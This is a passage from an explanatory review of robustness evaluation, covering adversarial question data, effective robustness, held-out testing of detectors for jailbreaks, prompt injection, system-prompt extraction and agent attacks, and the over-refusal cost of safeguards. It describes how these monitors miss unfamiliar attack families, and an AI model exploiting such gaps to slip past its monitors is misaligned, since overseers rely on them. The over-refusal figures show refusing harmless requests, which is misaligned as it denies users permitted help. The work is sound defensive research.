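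Most of the harm came from keeping only the questions that fooled BERT. With the original data included, training on a random draw from the BERT group gave scores as good on the adversarial datasets as training on the BERT-fooling questions, and averaged only 1.3 points less than training on ordinary questions on the eleven other datasets. If a fraction p of questions resemble the adversarial datasets and the rest resemble the eleven others, adding the BERT-fooling questions is better than adding ordinary ones only when p is above about 43%. Adding the random draw is better than adding ordinary questions when p is above about 14%.

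The size of the loss also depended on which model the workers were trying to fool. Without the original data, RoBERTa averaged 2.7 points lower on the eleven sets when trained on questions written to fool ELECTRA than when trained on ordinary questions. With questions written to fool BERT, the gap was 7.3 points. When the team trained BERT itself on the questions written to fool it, it did worse than with ordinary questions on all twelve MRQA datasets, though its scores varied a lot between runs.

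Part of the explanation is that workers asked fewer of the kinds of questions BERT could answer. In held-out sets of 1,130 questions each, "when" began 148 of the ordinary questions, 103 of those drawn at random from the BERT group, and 50 of those that fooled BERT. For "who", the counts were 220, 182 and 159. A model trained on the questions that fooled BERT therefore gets fewer examples about dates and people, which are common in other datasets. The adversarial samples also had more questions that needed numerical reasoning, which probably helped on DROP.

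Questions with wrong or ambiguous reference answers may be another cause. Such questions will often count as fooling the model, and the team had checked only about a fifth of all the questions, so the ones that fooled the model probably included more errors. Kaushik and colleagues suggest asking workers to edit existing questions instead of inventing new ones, which would keep the mix of subjects closer to that of ordinary data.

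### Effective robustness

A higher score on natural questions can also mislead, because a model that improves overall will usually improve on them too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two effects by predicting how well an ordinary model with the same clean accuracy would do:

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy predicted from clean accuracy

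To make the prediction, they test many models without a robustness fix and fit a straight line to their accuracies. They first convert each accuracy p to ln(p / (1 − p)), the log odds of a right answer, because the relationship is closer to a straight line on that scale.

Suppose that a shift halves the odds of a right answer for every ordinary model. A model with 75% clean accuracy has odds of 3 to 1, which fall to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. The table applies this invented trend to two fixes for that model:

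| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under shift | Predicted under shift | Effective robustness | Change under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 60% | 60% | 0 | |
| With fix A | 80% | 66% | 66.7% | −0.7 points | +6 points |
| With fix B | 70% | 58% | 53.8% | +4.2 points | −2 points |

Fix A makes the model more accurate but not more robust, since an ordinary model with 80% clean accuracy would do slightly better under the shift. Fix B makes the model more robust than its clean accuracy predicts, but it gets fewer items right than the original model on both test sets. Taori and colleagues call the last column relative robustness and say a useful fix should be positive on both measures. A developer choosing between the two fixes should prefer A, because it gets more items right on both test sets.

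They evaluated 204 classifiers trained for ImageNet, a dataset of labelled photographs, under 213 test conditions. The natural shifts used only unaltered images, from sources such as ImageNetV2 (a newly collected copy of the ImageNet test set), photographs of objects in varied scenes, and video frames. An ordinary model's clean accuracy almost perfectly predicted its accuracy on ImageNetV2.

Most fixes gave little or no effective robustness on the newly collected datasets. Robustness to artificial changes was also a poor predictor of robustness to natural shifts. Among models with a fix or extra training data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated at 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions such as noise and blur, and at −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Training on much larger datasets helped some models, but in the best case the accuracy drop on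 ImageNetV2 shrank only from 8.6 to 7.5 points. One network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

Adversarial training made models steadier across neighbouring video frames. On one video dataset, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. However, they had lost so much overall accuracy that those built on the standard ResNet-50 network still scored 8.5 points lower under the shift than the same network without the fix. Adversarial training was more successful on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, where one adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and scored 5.7 points higher than its counterpart without the fix. Gains against artificial attacks can therefore transfer to natural data, but developers have to measure the transfer for each kind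 of shift.

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in more than 350 question-answering models on 16 datasets. In many cases, a model's score on questions like its training data was enough to determine its score on other datasets. Training methods designed to improve robustness gave no significant benefit. Models that answered without task-specific training, or with only a few examples in the prompt, were more robust.

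### When the clean test favours one model

The prediction works only if clean accuracy is comparable across models. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed how it fails for models trained on different data. Researchers had used ImageNet as the clean test and found unusually high effective robustness in models trained on captioned images from the web. But ImageNet differs from those models' training data, which lowers their clean score. The prediction based on that score is then too low, so their ordinary performance under shift looks impressive.

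With ImageNet as the clean test, models trained on a web dataset called YFCC looked more robust than models trained on ImageNet. When Shi and colleagues instead used a test set drawn from YFCC, the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust.

Their remedy is to predict the shifted accuracy from both clean scores at once. If L(p) stands for ln(p / (1 − p)), the prediction becomes

L(predicted accuracy) = a × L(clean accuracy on dataset 1) + b × L(clean accuracy on dataset 2) + c

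where a, b and c come from fitting many models. With ImageNet as the only clean test, models trained on LAION, another web dataset, had an average effective robustness of 5.96 points over four shifts. With both clean tests, the average was zero. For the YFCC models, it fell from 2.59 points to 0.77. Some gains partly survived. One method, which averages a model's parameters from before and after further training, kept 4.68 of its 8.29 points in the LAION experiments, but Shi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion because the averaging may change what counts as the model's training data.

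The same problem arises whenever a fix adds training data from a new source. In the experiment by Kaushik and colleagues, adding ordinary crowdworker questions raised RoBERTa's exact match on held-out questions of that type from 32.7 to 75.0, while its score on the original validation set barely changed. A developer who checked only the original validation set would not see how much the model had learned about crowdworkers' questions, which are common in MRQA. Anyone who adds data should therefore have a clean test for the added source as well as the original one.

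Few developers can fit such a trend for a single fix. Shi and colleagues used 107 models for the LAION comparison, and their method requires knowing what every model was trained on, which rules out most commercial models. Training a control model on extra ordinary data usually takes fewer resources and is a more direct way to test whether the developer should have collected ordinary examples instead.

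### Natural edits to Wikipedia passages

Robustness to natural changes in a passage is a related problem, since the documents a system reads often change after its developers have tested it. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise*, studied this using Wikipedia's revision history. They located the revision that contained a test passage, replaced the passage with the next version of the same paragraph, and kept the question if its reference answers still appeared in the new version. The edits include copy-editing, added detail and vandalism.

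These edits did little harm on complete test sets. Sixteen older models lost between 0.2% and 1.0% of their F1 on edited passages from the first version of SQuAD. Wu and colleagues then built two challenge sets, of 234 and 442 questions, from cases where the edits had made such models fail. On these sets, more advanced language models lost between 4.4% and 28.28% of their score. GPT-4o's score, for example, fell from 93.2% to 85.9% on the smaller set.

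These larger drops do not measure how often ordinary edits cause errors, because the questions were chosen because they had caused errors. Taori and colleagues found that such selection can strongly distort a test. On a dataset containing only images that a particular network had misclassified, models less accurate than that network scored close to chance, while for more accurate models, each extra point on ImageNet brought at least eight points on this dataset. The language models in the Wikipedia experiment were not used to choose the questions, so their failures are more informative, but the selection still favoured edits that had made questions harder. On four other datasets without this selection, the changes for recent models ranged from a loss of 10% to a gain of 3%. The newest models tested date from 2024, so these figures do not show how the models of late 2026 would do.

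Wu and colleagues also retrained six of the older models on their usual data plus edited passages, which added 22,033 questions for one version of SQuAD and 32,993 for the other. Across the two challenge sets, F1 on edited passages rose in 10 of 12 comparisons, by 1.8 points on average over all twelve. F1 on the original passages fell in 10 of 12, by 1.9 points on average. The gap between original and edited passages shrank by about 3.8 points, but about half of this came from lower scores on the originals.

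Even the 1.8-point gain may not come from training on edited passages. The challenge questions come from cases in which models of this type had been right on the original passage and wrong on the edited one. Retraining the same models with only a different random starting point would probably remove some of those errors and some of the right answers, which alone would raise the edited score and lower the original one. The main comparison does not control for this. Training on artificial changes to letters and words also helped, sometimes more than training on natural edits, which is another reason to doubt that the models learned something specific to Wikipedia revisions.

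For the newer language models, Wu and colleagues put two pairs of original and edited examples in the prompt. They measure robustness as the percentage by which the score falls after an edit, so a model can appear more robust because it does worse on the original passages. On the larger challenge set, the drop for Llama-3.2-3B shrank from 10.29% to 0.53%, but only because its score on the original passages fell from 48.42% to 43.67%. Its score on the edited passages stayed at 43.44%.

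### Evidence that adversarial data can help more widely

The best evidence for adversarial data comes from a much longer collection effort. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds of collection for natural language inference, using ten passages as premises. In each round, workers wrote 550 hypotheses under each of three conditions: with no model, with a model that never changed, and with a model retrained after each round on all the data collected so far. At least three other workers checked each label.

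For the final test, three of the researchers and five outside experts wrote about 1,000 hypotheses without a model present. The model trained on data from the constantly updated condition made 26% fewer errors on this test than the one trained on ordinary data. Its training set was also slightly smaller, with 6,911 hypotheses that had passed the label check, compared with 7,684 in the ordinary set. Results on validation data pooled from all three conditions followed the same pattern.

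But after the first four rounds, ordinary data still gave the highest accuracy. By then, workers had written about 220 hypotheses per passage in each condition. Kaushik and colleagues trained on roughly three questions per passage, written against a model that never changed, so the two results are compatible. Adversarial writing may help only after ordinary writing has covered the common cases, and updating the model pushes workers to find new weaknesses instead of repeating one trick. The more thorough label checks may also have helped.

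It is uncertain how far this result extends. The test used the same ten passages as the training data, so it measured whether the models understood those passages better, not how they would do on new ones. The experts built the test without a model in the loop, but they meant it to be challenging, so it isn't a sample of ordinary use. The result shows that the losses from a single round aren't inevitable, but not that 20 rounds of adversarial questions would have reversed the losses on MRQA.

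Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, tested a different kind of transfer, from training on unanswerable questions to robustness under attack. They compared models trained on the first version of SQuAD with models trained on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions that crowdworkers wrote to resemble answerable ones. When the attack appended a distracting sentence to the passage, the SQuAD 2.0 models often replied that an answerable question had no answer. When the team made them give an answer, the SQuAD 2.0 version of RoBERTa had an F1 of 75.1 under attack, compared with 70.5 for the version trained on the first SQuAD.

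The advantage under attack carried over to four of five other datasets, where it averaged between 2.9 and 5.2 points across the three models tested. Without the attack, the average score on the same five datasets was slightly lower, at 53.7 compared with 54.5. This was mainly due to a 6.5-point loss on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. Training on the adversarial questions made the models more resistant to the attack on new datasets but did not raise their average score without it. SQuAD 2.0 also has more training questions, which may account for some of the benefit.

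### Choosing natural test sets and a control

A developer needs several sources of natural questions, because a fix can help on one source and hurt on another. RoBERTa trained only on the random draw from the BERT group scored 2.1 points higher on RACE than when trained on ordinary questions, but 4.5 points lower on NewsQA. The sources should differ in who wrote the questions, why they wrote them and what kind of text the answers come from. At least one should contain questions from people who wanted the answer, such as search queries or logged user requests. The developer should report results for each source as well as the average, since a fix that helps on most sources may not help on the one closest to its intended use.

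Datasets whose questions were chosen because a model failed on them belong with the adversarial tests, even if the individual questions are natural. Including DROP, one such dataset, in the MRQA average would reduce RoBERTa's apparent loss from BERT-fooling questions to 5.9 points from 7.3.

The developer should choose the sources of natural questions before training and not use them until every setting is final. Choosing the proportion of adversarial data by the model's score on these questions would be oracle selection, and the final score would no longer measure transfer to unfamiliar sources. If the proportion needs tuning for ordinary use, the developer can validate on one natural source and test on the others. For pretrained language models, it also helps to include questions written after the model's training data ends, because that data may include older test sets.

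The control model should be trained on an equal number of ordinary examples, because extra data can improve a model even when none of it is adversarial. Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (*Generalized but not Robust?*, 2022) trained BERT on Natural Questions and tested it on six other datasets. Adding five more question-answering datasets to the training data raised its average exact match from 32.91 to 42.69. Adding automatically altered copies of the original questions left it at 32.35, so the variety of the extra data matters as well as the amount.

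A control can also correct an unfairly bad result. When Gokhale and colleagues discarded the 90% of training questions whose answers a model could most easily guess from the passage alone, average exact match fell to 21.38. The remaining questions may have been poor training material, or there may just have been too few of them. In their separate experiment on images of digits, filtered data did only slightly worse on average than random samples of the same size, which suggests that much of the damage from filtering the digits came from having less data.

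For adversarial questions, a good control uses the same passages, the same pool of writers and the same number of questions per passage, and both models get the same training time and the same search for settings. Three scores on each natural source are enough: N0 for the original model, N1 for the model with adversarial data and Nc for the control. N1 − N0 shows whether users would notice an improvement, and N1 − Nc shows whether the improvement comes from the questions being adversarial. When questions that fooled BERT were added to RoBERTa's original data, these differences averaged −5.3 and −6.3 points on the eleven MRQA sets. If N1 − N0 is positive and N1 − Nc is negative, the fix has helped, but ordinary questions would have helped more.

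## 2025 and 2026: holding out whole attack families and datasets

A score on a held-out attack family depends partly on which family the developer held out. Several researchers who tested attack detectors in 2026 therefore held out each family or dataset in turn. Most of the detectors did much worse on the families or datasets left out of their training. One did almost perfectly, but its test was probably easy.

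### The procedure

1. Sort the attacks into families, or the whole collection into the datasets it came from, before training anything.
2. Set one group aside. Remove it from the training data, the validation data and any worked examples in a language model's prompt.
3. Train on the remaining groups, and use only those groups to choose the settings, including the detection threshold.
4. Score the model on the group set aside, together with harmless data it has not seen.
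5. Start again from an untrained model with the next group, until every group has had its turn.
6. Report the score for each group, then the mean.

Each round is called a fold. Developers normally train the deployed model on all the groups, so the fold scores estimate how well the training method would work on a new group. With only six or seven groups, that estimate is rough.

What a good score means depends on what the developer set aside:

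| Set aside | Still in training | A good score suggests that the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Individual items | Other items from the same datasets and families | Works on more of the same |
| A dataset | Similar attacks that other people collected | Does not depend on that dataset's wording or format |
| An attack family | Attacks built by other recipes, perhaps with the same goal | Works on an unfamiliar recipe |
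| An attack goal | Attacks that are after something else | Works even when attackers want something new |

For example, an attacker who wants a chatbot's hidden instructions can ask for them outright or send hundreds of automatically mutated requests. These are two attack families with the same goal. Getting the chatbot to explain how to make a weapon is a different goal. One dataset can contain several families, and the same family can appear in several datasets, so a developer who wants to hold out a family has to remove it from every dataset that contains it.

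### Seventeen datasets, one at a time

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied this procedure to probes that detect malicious prompts. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activity while the model processes a prompt. Fomin collected 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs, and attempts to extract a password. The harmless prompts include company emails and everyday requests. Two datasets used the same system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), so Fomin merged them, leaving 17 folds.

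The main measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, whole datasets held out |
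|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the share of pairs in the wrong order rises from 0.4% to 8.8%. This increase would not have shown up on a conventional test set, since the Llama detector's AUC was 0.997 on separate test items from the same sources.

The most likely reason is that a detector can do well by recognising the dataset. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so identifying one of them also reveals the label. A separate classifier identified the correct dataset from the model's internal features 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Single-label datasets don't explain the whole drop, though, because accuracy still fell by a weighted average of 12.5 points on five datasets that mix attacks with harmless prompts.

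Part of the fall in AUC may come from how the scores were pooled. A dataset with only attacks has no AUC of its own, so Fomin combined the scores from all the folds, which came from 17 different classifiers whose scales may not match. Duplicate prompts had the opposite effect and made the test easier. Exact duplicates shared between harmless datasets make up 10.5% of the prompts, so when Fomin held out one of those datasets, copies of some of its prompts stayed in training.

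Detection rates also varied widely around the average. The detector built on Llama caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, though both datasets consist mainly of direct requests for harmful content. It caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions hidden in tool outputs, while the detector built on the smallest Qwen model caught none of that dataset.

### Features that depend on one dataset

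Fomin also used sparse autoencoders to break the models' internal activity into features and look for the ones responsible. A linear detector gives each feature a weight. If a feature reflects attacks in general, its weight should stay about the same whichever dataset is missing from training. The retention of feature j is

r(j) = the lowest value, over all datasets i, of (weight of j when trained without dataset i) / (weight of j when trained on everything)

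Suppose a feature's weight is 2.0 with all the datasets, stays near 1.9 when most of them are left out one at a time, and falls to 0.06 without one particular dataset. Its retention is 0.06/2.0, or 3%. One of the real features had a retention of 3% because its weight depended on a single dataset in this way.

Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 50%. By that rule, 14 (28%) of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts for Llama, and 22 of 50 (44%) were for Gemma. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, it rises from 14% at a cut-off of 30% to 56% at a cut-off of 70%.

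Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active about as often on harmless prompts as on attacks, so a developer might have suspected them anyway. The other six were active at least 1.5 times as often on attacks as on harmless prompts, so they would have looked like good attack features to anyone who checked only that ratio.

But low retention doesn't prove that a feature is a quirk. If only one dataset contains attacks through tool outputs, a feature that correctly recognises such attacks will lose its weight when that dataset is left out. Weight can also shift between two features that carry the same information. When Fomin removed all 14 shortcuts, the average AUC on the mixed datasets barely moved, from 0.867 to 0.866, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore does not claim that these features cause the gap. Retention is more useful for choosing which features to inspect than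 for deciding which to delete.

### Seven remedies that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard ways to make a detector less dependent on the datasets it was trained on, six of them on Llama and the last on Gemma:

| Remedy | Change in accuracy on held-out datasets (points) |
|---|---|
| Penalise internal features from which a second network can identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Delete the 16 directions of internal activity that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
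| Weight examples by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight them by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
| Switch off the shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

The most informative experiment deleted the directions that identify datasets. This raised accuracy on LLMail, a dataset of malicious emails, by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Deleting 16 random directions instead changed overall accuracy by only 0.02 points. The directions that identify datasets therefore seem to overlap with the ones that identify attacks, which would explain why deleting the first damages the second. Fomin tuned the remedies only moderately, and other settings might do better.

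### Robust to changed attacks, blind to new ones

A developer without new attack families might make substitutes by altering known attacks. Zaro (2026) originally planned to do this for network intrusion detectors in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, and added held-out families only to confirm that the substitutes behaved like new attacks. The substitutes behaved differently, and that difference became the paper's subject.

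The detectors classify flows, which are records of network connections, each summarised by 82 numbers such as packet counts and duration. Zaro trained four kinds of model on a corrected public dataset and set each threshold to flag about 1% of harmless traffic. In the first test, an attacker could adjust 42 of the numbers, changing a typical one by up to about a factor of two. The worst-case score is the lowest detection rate across the adjustment methods Zaro tried. In the second test, Zaro left one of six attack families out of training.

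| Detection rate (%) | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, worst-case changes | 99.7 | 99.7 | 90.9 | 94.6 |
| Held out: denial of service | 98.8 | 97.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Held out: distributed denial of service | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Held out: port scans | 48.1 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Held out: password guessing | 57.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
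| Held out: botnets | 94.0 | 20.6 | 28.5 | 17.6 |
| Held out: web attacks | 58.8 | 8.7 | 16.3 | 6.2 |
| Mean of the six held-out families | 76.2 | 40.2 | 25.8 | 22.8 |

The transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, caught 94.6% of altered attacks but only 22.8% of attacks from unseen families. An altered attack stays close to the original, while an attack from a new family may look nothing like those the model was trained on.

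Weak attacks, the usual reason for an inflated robustness score, cannot explain this gap for the two tree-based models (random forest and XGBoost). Zaro used an exact search over every permitted change to a sample of flows and proved that at least 99.8% of them could not be altered to escape detection. Despite this robustness, XGBoost missed about 60% of attacks from new families.

Even a mean of 22.8% overstates how well the transformer handles unfamiliar attacks. Most of it comes from the fold that held out distributed denial of service, in which many machines flood a target with traffic. The training data for that fold still included ordinary denial of service, which does the same from fewer machines. Without that fold, the transformer's mean is 7.4%.

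The six results differ so much that their mean has a standard error of about 16 points, if we treat the attack families as a random sample of possible ones. Zaro's published intervals are narrower because they cover only the variation between five repetitions with different random samples and starting points. The transformer caught 88.2% of botnet traffic in one repetition and none in the other four, so a developer who ran each fold once could have concluded that it catches most botnet traffic or that it catches none.

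The same attack family can also be harder to detect in one dataset than in another. XGBoost caught 4.2% of unseen password-guessing attacks on the first dataset and all of them on the second. The overall gap between the two tests remained on the second dataset, at 16.5 points for the random forest, 28.1 for XGBoost and 67.9 for the convolutional network.

These results also show why AUC alone is not enough. XGBoost had an AUC of 0.949 on unseen port scans but caught under 10% of them. Most port scans scored higher than most harmless traffic but still fell below the threshold, which only the highest-scoring 1% of harmless traffic exceeded. The same caution applies to Fomin's AUC of 0.912. At a threshold that flags 0.4% of harmless prompts, the Llama detector caught between 11.5% and 45.8% of attacks, depending on the category.

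### A detector that caught 99.98%

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* reports a very different result. Its detector, AdvGuard, links each query in a session to the most similar earlier one. Repeatedly rewording a request for the hidden instructions produces a growing cluster of linked queries. A small neural network then classifies the cluster as an attack or not, based on its shape and the strength of its links.

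The paper held out four attack families in turn:

| Held-out family | How it produces queries | Recall (%) | False positives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and others | Repeated paraphrasing | 100 | 0 |
| PLeak | Optimisation against a stand-in model | 99.90 | 0 |
| LeakAgent | A trained attacking agent | 100 | 0 |
| PromptFuzz | Random mutation | 100 | 0 |

Recall is the share of attacks caught. Each fold had about 2,000 test clusters, half of them attacks, so the only imperfect score means about one missed cluster.

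The four families are different pieces of software, but they may look like a single family to this network. Its input covers only how similar the queries are and how they link together, not their wording, and all four methods produce many variations on a theme. PromptFuzz was built to test whether injected text can override a model's instructions, not to extract hidden ones, and the network still detected all of it. This suggests that the network detects repeated variation, whatever the purpose.

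The paper's test setup may have made the pattern stronger than it would be in practice. Some attacks refine their queries on a stand-in model, and in the paper's tests all the candidate queries went to the protected chatbot. A real attacker could refine them in private and send only the best few.

The harmless data are a bigger concern. They were split item by item, with 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing, and the paper describes no held-out harmless source. In every fold, the test combined new attacks with the kind of harmless traffic the network had seen in training. The network could succeed by learning to recognize those harmless sources and flagging everything else.

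Catching the attacks was also easier than avoiding false positives. In a separate comparison, a crude rule flagged any cluster of at least ten queries whose total similarity reached a fixed value. It caught between 99.9% and 100% of attacks in three sets of conversations, but its false positive rate ranged from 5.6% to 17.7% because people also ask series of related questions for innocent reasons. To improve on the rule, the network has to tell those people apart from attackers, and a test with familiar harmless data is weak evidence that it can.

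The detector's results on attack families it knew also suggest that the split was easy. In the paper's main test, which used those families, recall went as low as 91.1% and the false-positive rate as high as 3.4%. A detector shouldn't do better on attacks it has never seen. The two tests aren't directly comparable, since the main one scores individual queries in a mixed stream and the other scores finished clusters, half of them attacks. The 99.98% figure therefore describes an easier task than the detector would face in use.

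None of this shows that AdvGuard generalises badly. If every attack that works by rewording leaves the same kind of cluster, then a detector built around clusters should catch new ones, and ignoring the wording is a sensible design. Three further tests would help to establish how far it generalises:

- Run the crude rule on the same folds. If it also catches nearly everything with no false positives, the folds are too easy to show what the network adds.
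- Hold out a source of harmless conversations along with each attack family, preferably one in which people repeatedly revise the same document or piece of code.
- Use attacks that need only a few queries, or queries that don't resemble each other. AdvGuard examines clusters only once they contain 30 queries. Until then it relies on a filter for single queries, which caught 69% of attacks in one of the paper's comparisons and at least 95% in another.

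### Holding out harmless sessions too

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) held out harmless data with each attack family in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. They recorded 4,047 sessions, some under attack, in which an AI agent used tools such as file readers and command shells. Each recording has an application record, which contains the prompt, the tool descriptions and the agent's transcript, and a system record, which lists the tools' requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or contacting another machine.

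The team sorted 12 attack techniques into seven families using threat categories from OWASP, a software security organisation. When they held out a family, they also removed the harmless sessions that had run on the same tool servers or built-in tools. A detector therefore couldn't pass by remembering what normal use of those tools looked like. Here are the AUCs for two of the ten detectors:

| Detector | Evidence | Families seen in training | Families held out |
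|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Application record | 0.922 | 0.703 |
| XGBoost | System record | 0.931 | 0.750 |
| XGBoost | Both | 0.988 | 0.850 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | Application record | 0.925 | 0.688 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | System record | 0.977 | 0.922 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 0.984 | 0.791 |

Every score fell on new attack families, some much more than others, so a developer may need to choose a different version. Llama did best with both records on familiar families, but on new ones, adding the application record to the system record lowered its AUC from 0.922 to 0.791. Seven of the ten detectors still did best with both records on new families, so Llama's result is not a general argument against combining them.

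These folds have limits too. Tampered tool servers appear in all seven families, so every detector was trained on attacks that arrived by that route. The folds also range from 35 to 508 successful attacks but count equally in the mean.

All the sessions also used the same agent software. King and colleagues recorded 592 more sessions with a different agent, then tested detectors on attack families the detectors had seen in training. The AUC of one detector, TabPFN, fell to 0.662, from 0.874 on unseen families with the original agent. The team traced most of the drop to a single feature, the number of temporary files a session touched. The original agent always wrote some temporary files, while 57% of the new sessions touched none. Holding out each attack family in turn could not have exposed this problem, because the original agent wrote temporary files in every fold. The other three detectors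 in this test did better, with AUCs between 0.842 and 0.998.

### Deciding whether two families are distinct

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as an attack family, so the same attack can belong to different families depending on how they sort it. A command hidden in a web page and one hidden in an agent's memory file arrive by different routes but may do the same thing once they run. King and colleagues sort attacks by what a monitor can observe, so they would put these two in the same family. To claim that a detector works on new routes, a developer should sort by route instead.

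The attacks need to differ in the features that the detector uses, and AdvGuard's four families suggest that different names or software don't guarantee this. Developers can measure the difference by comparing attacks in the detector's internal representation. Fomin did so and found AdvBench and HarmBench unusually close, with an average similarity of 0.625, compared with 0.550 between them and other datasets.

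When Fomin held out whole categories of attack instead of single datasets, accuracy on direct harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because training on AdvBench could no longer improve accuracy on HarmBench, or the reverse. Accuracy fell only from 70.8% to 69.8% on jailbreaks and from 62.3% to 61.6% on hidden instructions. Holding out one dataset was therefore a reasonable test of new jailbreaks but a lenient test of new harmful requests.

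A more direct check is to train on one attack family and test on the other, then swap them. In Zaro's results, all four models caught every distributed attack when the training data included ordinary denial of service. But when it included distributed attacks instead, the two neural networks caught only about 4% of the ordinary ones. A developer who ran only the first test would have concluded that the two were the same family.

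But the definition can't rest on transfer alone, because it would then determine the result: every held-out test will fail if developers call two families distinct only when a detector fails to transfer between them, and every test will pass if they merge whatever transfers badly. It is better to group attacks in advance by how they work, then publish the similarities between groups next to the results. Readers can then see that the 100% result on distributed denial of service came after training on a closely related attack. When in doubt, developers should merge similar groups, since this makes the test harder and the claim safer.

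If the detector will handle new kinds of users or documents, at least one source of harmless data should also stay out of training, validation and the choice of threshold.

### When a held-out family stops being held out

Suppose a team trains a detector without any attacks that arrive through tool outputs, and the detector catches 40% of them in testing. The developers read some of the missed attacks, add a feature that looks for commands inside tool outputs, and retrain, again without this attack family. The detector now catches 75%. It has still never trained on such an attack, as the procedure requires, but the developers chose the feature because of those attacks. The 75% therefore no longer estimates how well the detector would do on a family that nobody had looked at.

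Choosing settings has the same effect, and we can estimate its size from Fomin's results. For Llama, Fomin published held-out accuracy for seven combinations of network layer and position in the prompt. The combination used for the main results averages 80.6% over the 17 datasets, each counted equally. If a developer instead reported the best of the seven for each dataset, the average would rise to 85.8% without any improvement in the detector.

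An honest choice for each dataset would use only the results on the other sixteen. By my calculation from the published figures, this gives an average of about 78%, and most of the difference comes from the LLMail emails. The combination that does best on the other sixteen datasets catches only 29.1% of LLMail's attacks, while the best combination for LLMail itself catches 84.0%. (Even this isn't a completely clean test, because LLMail was in the training data when Fomin scored the others.)

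Rotation makes the problem worse in one respect, because after one full round the developer has seen results on every family, and any change made in response draws on all of them. Rotation is still a good way to compare designs during development, but it can't also provide the final score.

For that, a developer needs a family that was never part of the rotation. If the team revises the fix after a disappointing result on that family, the family becomes part of the development data, and the next version must be tested on a new one. New families are scarce, so teams will sometimes have to reuse one, and should then report what they changed in response to its earlier results.

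## 2025 and 2026: what a fix costs on ordinary inputs

Most people who use a chatbot never attack it, but a safeguard can still make it worse for them. The safeguard may lower the quality of answers, for example by causing more arithmetic mistakes. It may also block harmless requests, either because the model refuses them (over-refusal) or because a detector in front of the model flags them by mistake. Developers have to measure answer quality and wrongly blocked requests separately, because either can get worse without the other. For example, a model can refuse more often and still do as well as before on exam questions.

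A test made only of attacks doesn't measure how a fix affects ordinary inputs. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page describes one with 400 harmful requests, in which a classifier judges each reply as safe or unsafe. A program that refused every message, or answered every message with gibberish, would get a perfect score. It would also score 0%, the best possible result, on Gray Swan's test of chemical-weapons safeguards, where OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% in November 2026.

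### Amplifying a refusal feature

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, made a small chatbot, Phi-3 Mini, refuse more often without retraining it:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activity after its sixth layer, which gave them 24,576 features.
2. They asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and listed the features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. There were fewer than 100.
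3. They held candidate features at a high value and counted refusals on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a dataset of harmful and harmless requests, some of them disguised as role play. One feature, number 22373, raised refusals of harmful requests most consistently.
4. They compared strengths and kept two, 10 as a compromise and 12 for the most refusals.

The feature then stays at the chosen value for every input, harmful or not. For comparison, the team tried instructing the model to consider safety before answering.

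| Result (%) | No fix | Safety instruction | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful Wild Guard requests refused | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Crescendo attacks that succeeded | 55.9 | 29.4 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| Harmless Wild Guard requests refused | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| Harmless XSTest requests refused | 21.6 | 55.2 | 36.4 | 45.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) correct | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
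| GSM8K (maths word problems) correct | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

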